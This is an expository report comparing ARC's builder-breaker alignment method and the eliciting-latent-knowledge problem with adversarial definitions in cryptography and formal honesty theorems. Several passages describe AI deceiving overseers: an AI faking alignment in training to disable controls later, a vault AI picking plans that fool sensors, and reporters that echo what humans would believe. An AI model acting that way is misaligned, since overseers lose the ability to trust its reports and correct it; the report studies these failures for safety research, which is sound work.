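# Adversarial worst-case reasoning in cryptography and mathematics as precedents for counterexample-driven alignment

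## The builder-breaker game and the problem it was made for

The builder-breaker game is a research method in AI alignment, the branch of AI safety that tries to make AI systems do what people mean by their requests. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presented it as the working method of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that Paul Christiano heads. One player, the builder, proposes a way to train an AI. The other, the breaker, describes a plausible world in which that training gives a bad result. Such a world is a counterexample, and one is enough to defeat the proposal. Both players work on paper, and often one person plays both parts.

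People in other fields have been attacking their own claims for much longer. Cryptographers define a cipher's security by what an attacker cannot do with it, armies and companies appoint red teams to attack their own plans, and mathematicians look for cases in which a supposed theorem fails. The records of these practices, some of them embarrassing, provide a basis for judging ARC's method. However, the method's rules make little sense without the problem ARC designed them for, which begins with how developers train AI.

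### What training selects for

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers choose a loss function L, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the ones they want on a set of training examples. Gradient descent then calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each step changes the parameters θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. After enough steps, the network has a low loss on the training examples.

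Nothing in the formula refers to how the network gets its score. Two networks that give the same outputs on every training example have the same loss, whatever goes on inside them, and it is often hard to say in advance which of the two gradient descent will reach. The essay *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* applies this to motives. An AI that wants high scores, an AI that plays along in order to gain power later, and an AI with a patchwork of habits that happened to pay off may all behave alike during training. After deployment the power-seeker has reason to disable its overseers' controls and the others may not. (The essay's author grants that selection is only part of the story, since an AI's later reflection may also change its aims.)

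When reviewers can read what a weak model did and tell whether it was bad, they can adjust the training and try again. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) argues that alignment becomes hard when this stops working. A system smarter than its overseers may do things too complex for them to follow, with faults too subtle for them to catch, which leaves them no ground truth to train against. Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, thought in November 2025 that developers had not really met this problem yet. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, his colleague Jan Leike described the field as still working "on easy mode".

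It has become less easy since. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) listed AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical obstacle to safety testing. It added that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so human staff may struggle to verify the oversight. Even so, the systems that worry alignment researchers most, which would be much better than people at almost everything, do not exist yet. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said there was a reasonable chance they would arrive within a year. Until they do, nobody can experiment on them, and if the experiment is to wait and see whether such a system deceives its makers, a bad result might leave no safe way to repeat it.

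### The SmartVault

Christiano and his co-authors posed their problem through an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It has a camera and many other sensors and moving parts, too many for its owner to operate, so an AI operates them. The AI's central network, the predictor, takes in the camera's footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts the footage to come. People watch and rate such forecasts, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then goes through candidate action sequences and carries out the one with the best-rated forecast.

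Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people judge them by the forecast alone. This fails if a sequence lets a thief take the diamond but leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal or feeds the camera a false picture, because its forecast looks as good as that of a plan that keeps the diamond safe. The AI needs no malice to choose such a sequence, since it is searching for actions that produce good footage.

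The predictor, however, must have registered the theft in some form, because it could hardly predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a robbery without inferring that someone tampered with the camera. In this sense the model "knows" something its owner would want to know. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including facts that its trainers cannot check.

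Christiano and colleagues favoured using many independent sensors, such as extra cameras, but were unwilling to depend on them, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool every sensor, and partly because the owner would be in a permanent contest with an AI searching for ways round each new device. They wanted the owner to be able to ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an honest answer, which would be enough to reject the bad plans without understanding how the tampering worked. The part of the model trained to answer such questions is the reporter, an extra output branch that draws on the same internal computation as the forecast. A solution may use only a little more computation than training the AI without it, since developers would otherwise have a reason to leave it out.

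### One round

A round of the game has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, a possible world in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy might produce instead.
5. The builder may contest the scenario, by demanding more detail, by finding an inconsistency, or by arguing that the strategy would produce the right reporter after all.

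If the builder wins the argument at the fifth step, the breaker has to find a new counterexample. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy.

In the SmartVault example, the builder first proposes training the reporter on easy questions. A weak AI runs the vault for a while, so people can tell everything that happened from the footage and the AI's actions, and any tampering it attempts is obvious. People answer questions about these episodes, and gradient descent trains the reporter to match their answers. The builder hopes that a reporter that is honest about easy cases will stay honest about hard ones. This hope is reasonable because the predictor has already formed a model of the scene, and putting that model into words might be the most natural way for the reporter to get the easy answers right.

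For the test case, the breaker has to specify how the predictor and the human think, and supposes that each reasons using a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability of a complete state of the world. To draw an inference, the reasoner fixes the variables it has observed and computes the probabilities of the rest. The simplest way is to list every state that fits the observations and compare their probabilities, but this is too slow to be practical for a large net.

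The two nets contain different variables. The predictor's might have one for each point in space, recording what is there. The human's has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The builder wants a reporter called the direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents as true by computing each human variable from the predictor's variables. For the diamond, it searches the points in space until it finds the diamond, then looks up which of the human's categories that location belongs to.

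The breaker answers with the human simulator, a reporter that outputs what a human would believe after seeing the same evidence. It extracts only the footage and the actions from the predictor and runs the human's inference on them.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A person who cannot decode a sequence of actions gives theft a 10% chance beforehand, and expects the camera to keep showing a diamond with probability 0.99 if there is no theft and 0.01 if there is. When the screen shows a diamond, the person's probability of theft drops to (0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99), or about 0.1%. The predictor's net, unlike the person's, includes the fact that these actions overwrite the camera's signal and leave the door open. It therefore gives theft a 95% probability, and the picture does not lower this because the screen would show a diamond with or without a theft.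 When asked whether the diamond is still in the room, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

This difference never appears in training. Let z(x) be what happened in episode x, and h(x) what a person would conclude from watching it. The direct translator outputs z(x), at least where the predictor has understood the episode, and the human simulator outputs h(x). The builder chose training episodes that people would always judge correctly, so h(x) = z(x) in all of them. Both reporters therefore answer every training question correctly and have the same loss, so the training data don't steer gradient descent toward either one. Their answers differ only when a stronger AI finds plans that a person cannot see through.

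If the training set contained even a single human mistake, the human simulator would copy it and score better than the honest reporter, because the labels are what people said. Christiano and colleagues assumed flawless labels because they saw plausible ways to reduce errors and thought the problem looked hard enough without errors.

The builder can object that no real network is a tidy Bayes net. The three authors agree that a real one would mix rules of thumb, several kinds of model and methods for which nobody has a name. They defend the test case on the grounds that it involves no contradiction and nothing physically impossible, that some reasoning of this kind is likely to occur inside a capable model, and that it would be odd for a method to work on messy minds and fail on simple ones. Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, an earlier account of the same approach, remarks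 that he had seen no alignment scheme that depended on complexity to work. This is a good answer to anyone who holds that training on easy questions must yield an honest reporter, but ARC did not estimate how often real training would yield a human simulator. The breaker still wins under the rules of the game, as it did again in later rounds against cleverer strategies.

Objections at the fifth step sometimes succeed. In one of Christiano's failure stories, an AI predicted the world by simulating it at the level of atoms. This was impossible because the computer running the simulation was part of the world, so it would have had to simulate itself in full detail. He rewrote the story with a less extreme model that was still alien to human thinking, and concluded that this version could happen.

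### What the breaker has to show

To win, the breaker must argue that the model understood the question, that its answer was unambiguously wrong, and that it had the knowledge to answer correctly. A wrong answer from the reporter is not enough on its own, because a model may be wrong through ignorance.

A model understands a question well enough if it can predict how people would answer more or less any hypothetical question about the terms involved. For an answer to be unambiguously wrong, the question should usually be about something concrete and easy to grasp, and the case should be a central one. Stealing the diamond and leaving a fake in its place is a central case of robbery, but a breaker who relied on a thief replacing its atoms one at a time over many years would be arguing about what "robbery" means. The clearest sign that the model knows better than its answer is that it correctly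 predicts the visible consequences of an event while answering that the event did not happen.

Christiano and his co-authors have no formal definition of knowledge. In an appendix they list features that together make a strong case for it. These include some part of the model's computation that reliably tracks the fact in question and lowers the model's loss by doing so. Cotra, replying to a reader under ARC's announcement of the work, explained that the demand still applies if a thief uses technology that no person could understand even with the AI's help. Anyone can understand that the diamond is gone.

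Another reader, Charlie Steiner, doubted that being "the same diamond" is a property of the diamond itself. He argued that human judgements depend on how humans model the world, and that an AI that searches hard enough may find cases where this matters. ARC's side conceded that it had no precise definition of an unambiguous case, and preferred to use its rough criteria to settle particular disputes. That is reasonable while every proposed strategy has a flagrant counterexample. It would work much less well if only borderline counterexamples remained, though in ARC's view the research would have come a long way by then.

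### Why the worst case

The harshest feature of the game is its worst-case standard, under which a strategy must work in every case that the players cannot rule out, however unlikely. ARC uses this standard mainly because it fears that a strategy that works for AI of roughly human ability may fail soon afterwards, as systems overtake people in one important area after another, and that the warning may come too late for anyone to develop a replacement. A strategy that works no matter what the model has learned or how large it grows would remove that fear.

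The other reasons are practical. Researchers can examine many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one, and they can use the simplest test cases they can think of, since a strategy that is supposed to work everywhere must work there too. They can also study failures that existing models are too weak to exhibit. This mattered to Christiano and colleagues because they expected the world to urgently need the results soon after such experiments become easy. An ambitious target also narrows the search because it rules out most candidates early. For these reasons, they thought the worst-case problem might be easier than the practical one.

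How bad a case the breaker may invoke depends on the word "plausible", which has no precise boundary. A reader of Christiano's essay described a scale from strategies for which failure is merely not the most likely outcome to strategies for which failure is not even logically and physically possible. Christiano replied that he did not think he needed a firm line at the far end, and that it was fine if the remaining failure stories became less and less plausible as the work went on.

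A drawback of the game is that it discards strategies that might have worked well in practice. The builder might also have no way to win. Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, and hoped that failing to find one would at least expose simple cases in which misalignment looks unavoidable. He also thought there was a roughly 50% chance that no great theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter.

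Many machine-learning researchers suspected that theoretical work on alignment had no way of finding out when it was wrong. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (ELK) shares much of this worry and offers the game as the remedy, describing its place in the research as similar to "the role of proof in theoretical fields or experiment in empirical fields". The report allows strategies and counterexamples to stay vague, as a mathematician might leave a proof informal, provided that any step can be made precise on demand. It treats an inability to do so as a failure that the researchers should learn from.

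ARC's claim for its game is a large one, and it is stronger for the breaker than for the builder. When the breaker wins, anyone can inspect the counterexample and see that the strategy fails in at least one case. When the breaker gives up, we learn only that capable people looked for a failure and did not find one. A proof would also have covered the cases they did not think of, and an experiment would have tested a real system. Christiano did not expect a proof of safety. He hoped at most for a convincing argument and some years of failed attempts to break it, and he pointed to the early days of modern cryptography as a time when researchers worked on a similar basis. Cryptographers, red teams and mathematicians have all had to decide how much to trust a claim that has survived attack so far, and in many cases they later found out whether they were right. The question for this report is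 which of these precedents support ARC's claim.

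## How cryptography turns an attacker into a definition

Until 1982, the main reason to trust a cipher was that clever people had tried and failed to break it. *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004) describes the field before then as schemes and attacks. A designer proposed a cipher, somebody broke it, and the designer repaired it or started again. ARC's builder and breaker are in much the same position today. Cryptographers got further by defining exactly what an attacker may do and what counts as success, which let them prove theorems about all feasible attackers at once.

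### From perfect secrecy to semantic security

An early exception was the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, which gave an exact definition of perfect secrecy. Before intercepting anything, the enemy has some idea of how likely each message is, say 70% for "attack" and 30% for "retreat". A cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing the encrypted message leaves these probabilities unchanged. Shannon assumed that the enemy has unlimited time and knows everything about the system except the key. He called the second assumption pessimistic and hence safe, and realistic in the long run, since users must expect an enemy to find out how their system works.

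The one-time pad meets this standard. The sender writes the message as a string of bits, chooses a key of equally many random bits, and combines the two with XOR, which gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree. Any message of that length could have produced the intercepted string, each under exactly one key, so the enemy learns nothing from it about which message was sent. The drawback is that the key must be as long as the message. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Every message must be able to produce the intercepted string, and each needs a different key to do so, because otherwise the recipient could not tell which message was sent.

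With a shorter key, an enemy with enough time can try every key, so secrecy depends on how much work an attack takes. Shannon warned that resisting the standard attacks was not enough, because many ciphers built to withstand every known method were later broken by new ones. He suggested designing a cipher so that breaking it would require solving a problem known to take a lot of work, but he had difficulty making such ideas precise enough to prove theorems about. Another 33 years passed before anyone had both a definition of secrecy for such ciphers and a proof that a cipher met it.

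A flaw in an encrypted card game helped to end the informal stage. In the 1970s cryptographers invented trapdoor functions, which anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can reverse. Shamir, Rivest and Adleman used related functions to encrypt the cards in a method for playing poker over the telephone. Richard Lipton noticed that the encryption revealed one bit about each hidden card. It turned a card's number x into x^k modulo p (the remainder after dividing x^k by a prime p). Because k was odd, the result was the remainder of a perfect square exactly when x was. This is easy to test, so a player could sort an opponent's cards into two groups without being able to read them.

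In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) saw a general weakness in trapdoor encryption, which they compared to covering one's face with a handkerchief. Close relatives still recognise the wearer, and strangers can still see height and hair colour. A function may be hard to reverse in general but easy to reverse on English sentences, or it may hide the whole number but reveal its last digit.

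Goldwasser and Micali's remedy, in *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), was semantic security, which requires that whatever an eavesdropper can feasibly compute about a message from its ciphertext could also be computed without the ciphertext. The paper defines this using games. In one, the attacker guesses some fact about a random message without seeing anything, and the best strategy is to name the most likely answer. In another, the attacker chooses which fact to guess and sees the encrypted message before guessing. The scheme is secure if no feasible attacker does noticeably better in the second game than is possible in the first. This is Shannon's perfect secrecy with a limit on the attacker's computing power.

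They also had a scheme that met the definition, provided that a certain problem in number theory is hard. The recipient publishes a number n, the product of two secret primes, and a number y that is not a square modulo either prime. To encrypt a bit, the sender picks a random x and sends x² modulo n for a 0 or yx² modulo n for a 1. For example, if n = 77, y = 6 and x = 2, the sender sends 4 for a 0 and 24 for a 1. The recipient knows that 7 is a factor of 77, and that a square not divisible by 7 leaves a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7. Dividing 4 by 7 leaves 4, so the bit is 0, while dividing 24 by 7 leaves 3, so the bit is 1. With primes of hundreds of digits, nobody knew an efficient way to tell the two cases apart without the factors. Each bit also has many possible encryptions, so an eavesdropper cannot recognise a repeated message.

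Rogaway adds that no one paper deserves all the credit, since Blum, Micali and Yao were defining random-looking bits at about the same time. Sloan's *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (1986) compared two early definitions of security by Goldwasser and Micali with one by Yao, and showed that the three were essentially equivalent once their wording was adjusted. Because the definitions look very different, their equivalence is some evidence that they captured a real idea.

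### The chosen-plaintext game

Goldwasser and Micali's attacker can only eavesdrop, but later definitions allow it to do much more. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can obtain encryptions of any messages it chooses, as it might by tricking the owner into encrypting them. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, it can also obtain decryptions of any ciphertext except the one it is trying to crack. Without this exception, no scheme could meet the definition. Rogaway describes this as a common pattern in which cryptographers allow for the unavoidable loss in the definition and require that the attacker gain nothing significant beyond it.

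One standard version of the chosen-plaintext game has four steps:

1. A referee picks a random secret key k and tosses a coin to choose a bit b, which is 0 or 1.
2. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. The referee encrypts m_b and returns the result.
3. The attacker may repeat step 2 up to q times, and may use earlier answers to choose later messages.
4. The attacker guesses b.

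The messages in a pair have equal length because ordinary encryption does not hide length. The attacker's advantage measures how much better it does than blind guessing:

Advantage = 2 × Pr[the guess is right] − 1

An attacker that guesses by tossing a coin has advantage 0, one that is right 75% of the time has advantage 0.5, and one that is always right has advantage 1. A scheme is secure if every feasible attacker has a negligible advantage. Early theorists defined "feasible" and "negligible" by how running time and advantage change as keys get longer. Rogaway and Mihir Bellare popularised another approach, which leaves both words undefined and gives users a formula for the advantage so they can decide how much risk to accept.

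Any deterministic scheme, meaning one that always encrypts a given message the same way, loses this game. The attacker first submits the pair ("yes", "yes"), padded to a standard length, and notes the answer. It then submits ("yes", "no"). If the second answer matches the first, b is 0, and otherwise b is 1. The attacker is right every time, so its advantage is 1, without learning anything about the key or how the cipher works. The same attack defeats the original form of RSA, the best-known trapdoor function, even if nobody can reverse that function.

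Randomness solves the problem. Let F_k be a function, determined by the key k, that maps n-bit strings to n-bit strings. To encrypt an n-bit message m, the sender picks a fresh random string r and sends the pair (r, F_k(r) XOR m). The recipient, who knows k, computes F_k(r) and applies XOR again to recover m. The attacker sees r but cannot compute F_k(r) without k.

The scheme is secure if F_k is pseudorandom, meaning that no feasible program can distinguish it from a function whose outputs were all chosen by coin tosses. The proof is a reduction. It takes any attacker A that wins the game and turns it into a program D that does what should be infeasible. D has access to a sealed box that contains either F_k or a truly random function, and must say which:

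1. D tosses a coin to choose b and starts A.
2. Whenever A submits a pair of messages, D picks a random r, feeds it to the box, combines the output with m_b by XOR, and gives A the result together with r.
3. When A guesses b, D answers "F_k" if the guess is right and "random" if it is wrong.

Let α be A's advantage. If the box contains F_k, A is playing the real game, so D answers "F_k" with probability 1/2 + α/2. If the box contains a random function and no r occurs twice, a fresh one-time pad covers every message, so A is right exactly half the time. Only a repeated r can help A. Among q random strings there are q(q − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the chance p of any repeat is at most q(q − 1)/2ⁿ⁺¹. Even if A always wins after a repeat, D answers "F_k" with probability at most 1/2 + p/2. Let ε be the difference between D's two probabilities of answering "F_k",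 which measures how well D tells the boxes apart. It is at least (α − p)/2, and therefore:

α ≤ 2ε + q(q − 1)/2ⁿ⁺¹

With n = 128 and q = 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion messages of 16 bytes each, the last term is less than 2⁸⁰/2¹²⁹ = 2⁻⁴⁹, about one in 560 trillion. (Unlike a random function, the standard cipher AES never gives two inputs the same output. Allowing for this adds at most 2⁻⁴⁸.) With the 64-bit blocks of the older cipher DES, the last term would be far above 1 for the same number of messages, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The danger is real, because after a few billion messages some r will probably repeat, and anyone who XORs the two encrypted messages then gets the XOR of the originals.

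### What the proof covers

D does not depend on how A works. The three steps are the same whether A uses statistics or mathematics that nobody has discovered yet. Since D takes only slightly longer than A, any feasible attack on the scheme gives a feasible way to recognise F_k. The reduction therefore covers attacks that nobody has invented, which deals with Shannon's complaint about ciphers designed against known methods. The builder in ARC's game has no comparable way to cover unknown attacks.

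The guarantee covers only attackers who follow the rules of the game. An attacker who measures a chip's power use while it encrypts is outside the game, and some schemes with valid proofs have failed in use. The theorem also doesn't give a value for ε. Nobody has proved that AES is pseudorandom, so users have to accept a hardness assumption, the unproved claim that some problem cannot be solved with feasible computation. Goldwasser and Micali acknowledged that complexity theory could not yet prove the kind of hardness they needed, so they relied on problems in number theory that mathematicians had failed to solve for centuries.

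In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Naor asked when such an assumption is worth having. He imagined Alice telling her colleague Bob about a new signature scheme, which rests on the assumption that nobody who has seen many of its signatures can produce another. Bob may well wonder whether this differs from assuming that the scheme is secure. A reduction proves that either the scheme is secure or the assumption is false, which is of little use if nobody would find out that the assumption is false.

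Naor therefore ranked assumptions by how easily someone could refute them in public. The assumption that factoring is hard is in the best class. The designer publishes a challenge, and anyone who solves it can prove it with the factors, which are easy to check. If only a tiny fraction of large numbers are easy to factor, a single published number would probably not be one of them. Naor's challenge therefore publishes a condition that many numbers satisfy, and the solver may factor any one of those numbers.

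The assumption that a block cipher such as AES is pseudorandom ranks lower. An attacker may choose each question based on earlier answers, so no fixed puzzle can represent the whole interaction, and the referee has to run the supposed attacker's program. Naor knew of pseudorandom functions based on factoring, but AES was several orders of magnitude faster than those. His lowest-ranked assumptions seem to have no workable test. One of these holds that any program that outputs two numbers of the form gᶻ and hᶻ must "know" z, in the sense that some equally fast program outputs the same numbers along with z. To refute it, someone would have to show that no such second program exists. ARC's breaker faces a related difficulty when arguing that a model knows something it does not report.

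Naor conceded that his ranking ignored a major reason for accepting an assumption, the history of attempts to defeat it. Cryptographers still use the failures of clever attackers as evidence, but they have concentrated that evidence on a small number of problems that support many schemes, so each failed attack on a problem counts in favour of every scheme that relies on it.

That evidence can still mislead. HAWK, a digital signature scheme under evaluation by the US standards agency NIST, had survived two years of expert review when one of Anthropic's AI models found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) recounts that the model worked largely alone for about 60 hours. Its discovery cut the work of recovering a key in the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme as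 a result. Problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which several newer encryption standards rely on, have fared better so far. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic released four AI-found papers on them on November 30, 2026. One contains a new quantum attack that poses no immediate threat, and the other three support the security of lattice schemes.

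Public challenges also depend on people publishing what they find. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) attributes an advisory from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and a joint warning from large technology companies to separate discoveries that OpenAI and Anthropic have not made public. Outsiders cannot yet check which assumptions those discoveries weaken.

### The definition that could not be met

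In the examples so far, cryptographers agreed on a goal and then found a scheme that met it, but with program obfuscation, the goal itself failed. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it still does the same job but nobody can understand it. A company could then give away software with a secret key inside, and users could run it without learning the key. Block's (2026) university lecture, *CS 594*, starts with the easy requirements: the obfuscator must run in reasonable time, and the new program must give the same output as the old one for every input. Defining "nobody can understand it" is much harder.

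The natural definition compares the obfuscated program to a sealed box. People should not feasibly be able to learn anything from its code that they could not also learn by feeding it inputs and observing the outputs. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six co-authors proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

Their counterexample uses two long random strings, s and t. Program C outputs t when its input is s, and 0 otherwise. Program T takes another program, runs it on s, and outputs 1 if the result is t, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who has the code of both, however scrambled, can run T on C and get 1. Running T on Z, a program that always outputs 0, gives 0. A person who can only query sealed boxes has no code for C to feed into T, and cannot tell C from Z without guessing s. If s has 128 bits, each guess has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of being right. The code therefore reveals something the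 box would hide, no matter how the obfuscator works. Barak and his co-authors then merged the two programs into one, which took extra work for circuits because a circuit of fixed size cannot take its own full description as input.

Nobody would write such a program for a practical purpose, just as nobody expects a real AI to reason with ARC's tidy Bayes nets. But the definition covered all programs, so one contrived exception was enough to show that it couldn't be met. The result was also stronger than a typical win for ARC's breaker, because it ruled out every obfuscator of the kind people wanted rather than defeating a single training strategy.

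The same paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. The attacker submits two programs of equal size that give identical outputs on every input, receives an obfuscated copy of one, and has to say which one it is. The counterexample does not apply here, because C and Z give different outputs on s.

The new definition does not specify any secret that the obfuscator must hide, but a short argument suggests that it is still strong enough to be useful. Suppose some rewriting of a program P would hide a secret. The rewritten program does the same job as P, so if P is padded to the same size, an attacker cannot tell the obfuscated versions of the two apart. Obfuscating the rewritten program cannot expose what the rewriting has already hidden. The obfuscated version of P must therefore hide the secret too, even if nobody ever discovers the rewriting.

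Finding an obfuscator that met even this goal took much longer. Garg and five colleagues proposed the first general candidate in 2013, using new algebraic tools whose security nobody understood well. In 2016 Miles, Sahai and Zhandry broke several of its successors by finding pairs of equivalent programs whose obfuscated versions they could tell apart. The University of Washington's Allen School (2020) counts more than 100 papers on the subject since 2001. Much of that work relied on new hardness assumptions made for one application, and cryptanalysts broke some of those assumptions.

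In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built an obfuscator from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons. Two concern systems of linear equations with errors. In one, nearly every equation is slightly wrong, and in the other, a few are completely wrong. The third concerns a generator of random-looking bits, each of which depends on only a few bits of the seed. The fourth concerns the kind of groups that elliptic curves provide. The proof requires these problems to be hard even for attackers with considerably more computing time than cryptographers usually allow. Sahai had also co-authored the 2001 impossibility proof, the 2013 candidate and the 2016 attacks.

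The definition did not change during those years, because breaking a candidate was not evidence against the goal. Researchers have continued to look for better constructions. Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022) noted that a quantum computer would break one of the assumptions behind the new obfuscators. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) report in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* that all the lattice-based alternatives rely on new, non-standard assumptions, many of which have already been broken. Practical use is also some way off. In its 2026 roadmap, the developer group PSE still listed obfuscating programs with 64 bits of input as a goal.

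Indistinguishability obfuscation has another weakness by Naor's standard. To judge whether an attacker has won, the referee must verify that the two programs give the same output on every input, and checking one input at a time takes 2⁶⁴ runs for 64-bit inputs. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) shows that an efficiently falsifiable variant can replace it in the paper's method for obfuscating programs that accept inputs of any length.

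### What definitions do

Rogaway thinks definitions have done more for cryptography than its algorithms or proofs, and that they are useful even where there is nothing yet to prove. His best evidence is how quickly one scheme was broken after its goal had been defined. For decades, engineers wanted encryption that both hid a message and showed whether anyone had tampered with it. They assumed they could combine a method for each, and nobody defined the joint goal until 2000. Soon afterwards the NSA released its own scheme, dual counter mode. Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and three other researchers also broke it right away.

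Rogaway attributes this to the definition, which specified exactly which rules an attacker had to follow and which goal to violate. The people involved were exceptionally good at breaking schemes, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the definition. Still, it is hard to believe that the NSA lacked talent, and Rogaway says that whoever first defines a complicated goal normally breaks all the existing schemes for it without much effort. If he is right, a precise definition of an honest reporter would help ARC's breaker at least as much as its builder.

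Rogaway also defends giving attackers unrealistic powers. Few real attackers can get any text they choose encrypted, but definitions that allow this lead to simple proofs, and ciphers like AES seem to meet them. ARC's case for worst-case reasoning is similar, except that ARC adopted its standard before it had any strategy that met it.

Definitions can be wrong too. Rogaway and Bellare published one for protocols that give two parties a shared secret key, but Charles Rackoff found a protocol that met it and was still unsafe in some applications. The definition required the attacker's test to come at the very end of the game, and removing that restriction fixed the problem. Rogaway expects most first attempts at a complex definition to contain poor choices or errors. In *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, Rogaway (2012) stressed that people invent definitions rather than discover them.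 He suspected that other fields could benefit from definitions as cryptography had, though in 2004 he admitted he had no particular evidence for this.

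## Theorems that put parts of alignment into a formal game

Alignment researchers have since begun to supply the kind of evidence Rogaway lacked. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) follows the cryptographers' method most closely. In one of its games, a referee trains a model, the attacker inspects it and writes a prompt, and the attacker wins if the answer fails a fixed test φ. The attacker's advantage is its chance of winning minus a failure rate that the definition tolerates. Someone has to write down φ, which is easy when the test checks arithmetic but hard when it must check whether a report about a diamond is honest.

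People therefore tend to formalise what they can define. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) models an AI that gives advice without knowing whether an attacker or a defender will receive it. The model is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The paper says most real interactions are not zero-sum, but it uses such games because they allow exact definitions of helpfulness and harmfulness. Similar compromises shaped the formal versions of ELK, hidden misbehaviour and debate between AIs.

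### A definition of honesty

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) models ELK with causal influence diagrams. These are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of variable, one for the AI's decisions and one for the score that training rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the AI sees that variable when it chooses. A variable is latent for the developers if they cannot see it. No arrow runs directly from such a variable to the score, because the developers cannot reward an answer for matching a fact they do not know.

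A change of circumstances, such as a jammed wind gauge at a weather station, replaces the probability table of one or more variables. An agent is defined as a rule that gives a policy for every such change. It is robustly capable if each policy earns the highest possible expected score. A training strategy consists of a score, a way of gathering data and an algorithm that turns the data into an agent.

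Let Y be the variable that a question asks about and D the agent's answer. The answer is truthful if D = Y. It is honest if D is the value that the agent's own model makes most probable, given what the agent sees:

Pr(Y = D | what the agent sees) ≥ Pr(Y = y | what the agent sees), for every possible value y

A football referee who repeats a linesman's mistaken offside call, or who overrules an accurate report because of a false belief that the linesmen took bribes, is honest but not truthful.

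With these definitions, the paper's Theorem 4.1 shows that honest and truthful policies coincide if what the agent sees is enough to settle the answer and the agent is capable enough, because its best guess is then always right. This is some reason for hope, since developers could then get honesty by rewarding truth, which they can sometimes check. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, that an agent which performs well under enough changes of circumstance must have learned the causal structure of its world.

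Problems arise when human evaluators cannot check the answers. In the paper's main example, a model gives each piece of code a label D, correct or incorrect. A human engineer gives a verdict E, and the model scores 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training uses 1,000 snippets simple enough for the engineer to judge perfectly. An honest model, which reports its own best guess about the code, can score 1,000. So can a model that predicts the engineer's verdict, which the paper calls an evaluation simulator and which is a generalised human simulator. Suppose the next 100 snippets have bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest model labels them all incorrect, while the simulator labels them correct. The engineer also judges them correct, so the simulator scores 100 and the honest model scores 0.

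Mistakes during training make this worse. Suppose 50 training snippets contain a type of bug that the engineer always misses. The honest model now scores 950 and the simulator 1,000, so every robustly capable agent is a simulator (Theorem 5.1). The theorem requires the mistakes to be learnable, meaning that in some training situation the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If the engineer instead mislabels 50 snippets at random, no agent can predict which ones, and the honest answer is still the best guess. The informal argument that a human simulator gains from any human mistake did not distinguish these two cases.

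Theorem 5.2 deals with an evaluator who is perfect in training but errs in at least one other situation. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce the simulator. The proof compares a score that rewards the best guess about Y with one that rewards matching E. In training, the same policies are best for both. An agent whose goal is the second score therefore shows no flaw until the evaluator errs, and an indifferent strategy does not rule it out.

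The theorem depends mostly on its definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, its algorithm may output either one. If a strategy is indifferent in this sense, the conclusion follows quickly, though it gives no probability for the bad outcome. ARC's builder had hoped that gradient descent would favour the honest reporter. That may still be true, but the theorem shows that developers who cannot demonstrate it have no guarantee, however good their feedback on the model's answers. This gives the builder a reason to turn to strategies that examine how a model reaches its answers.

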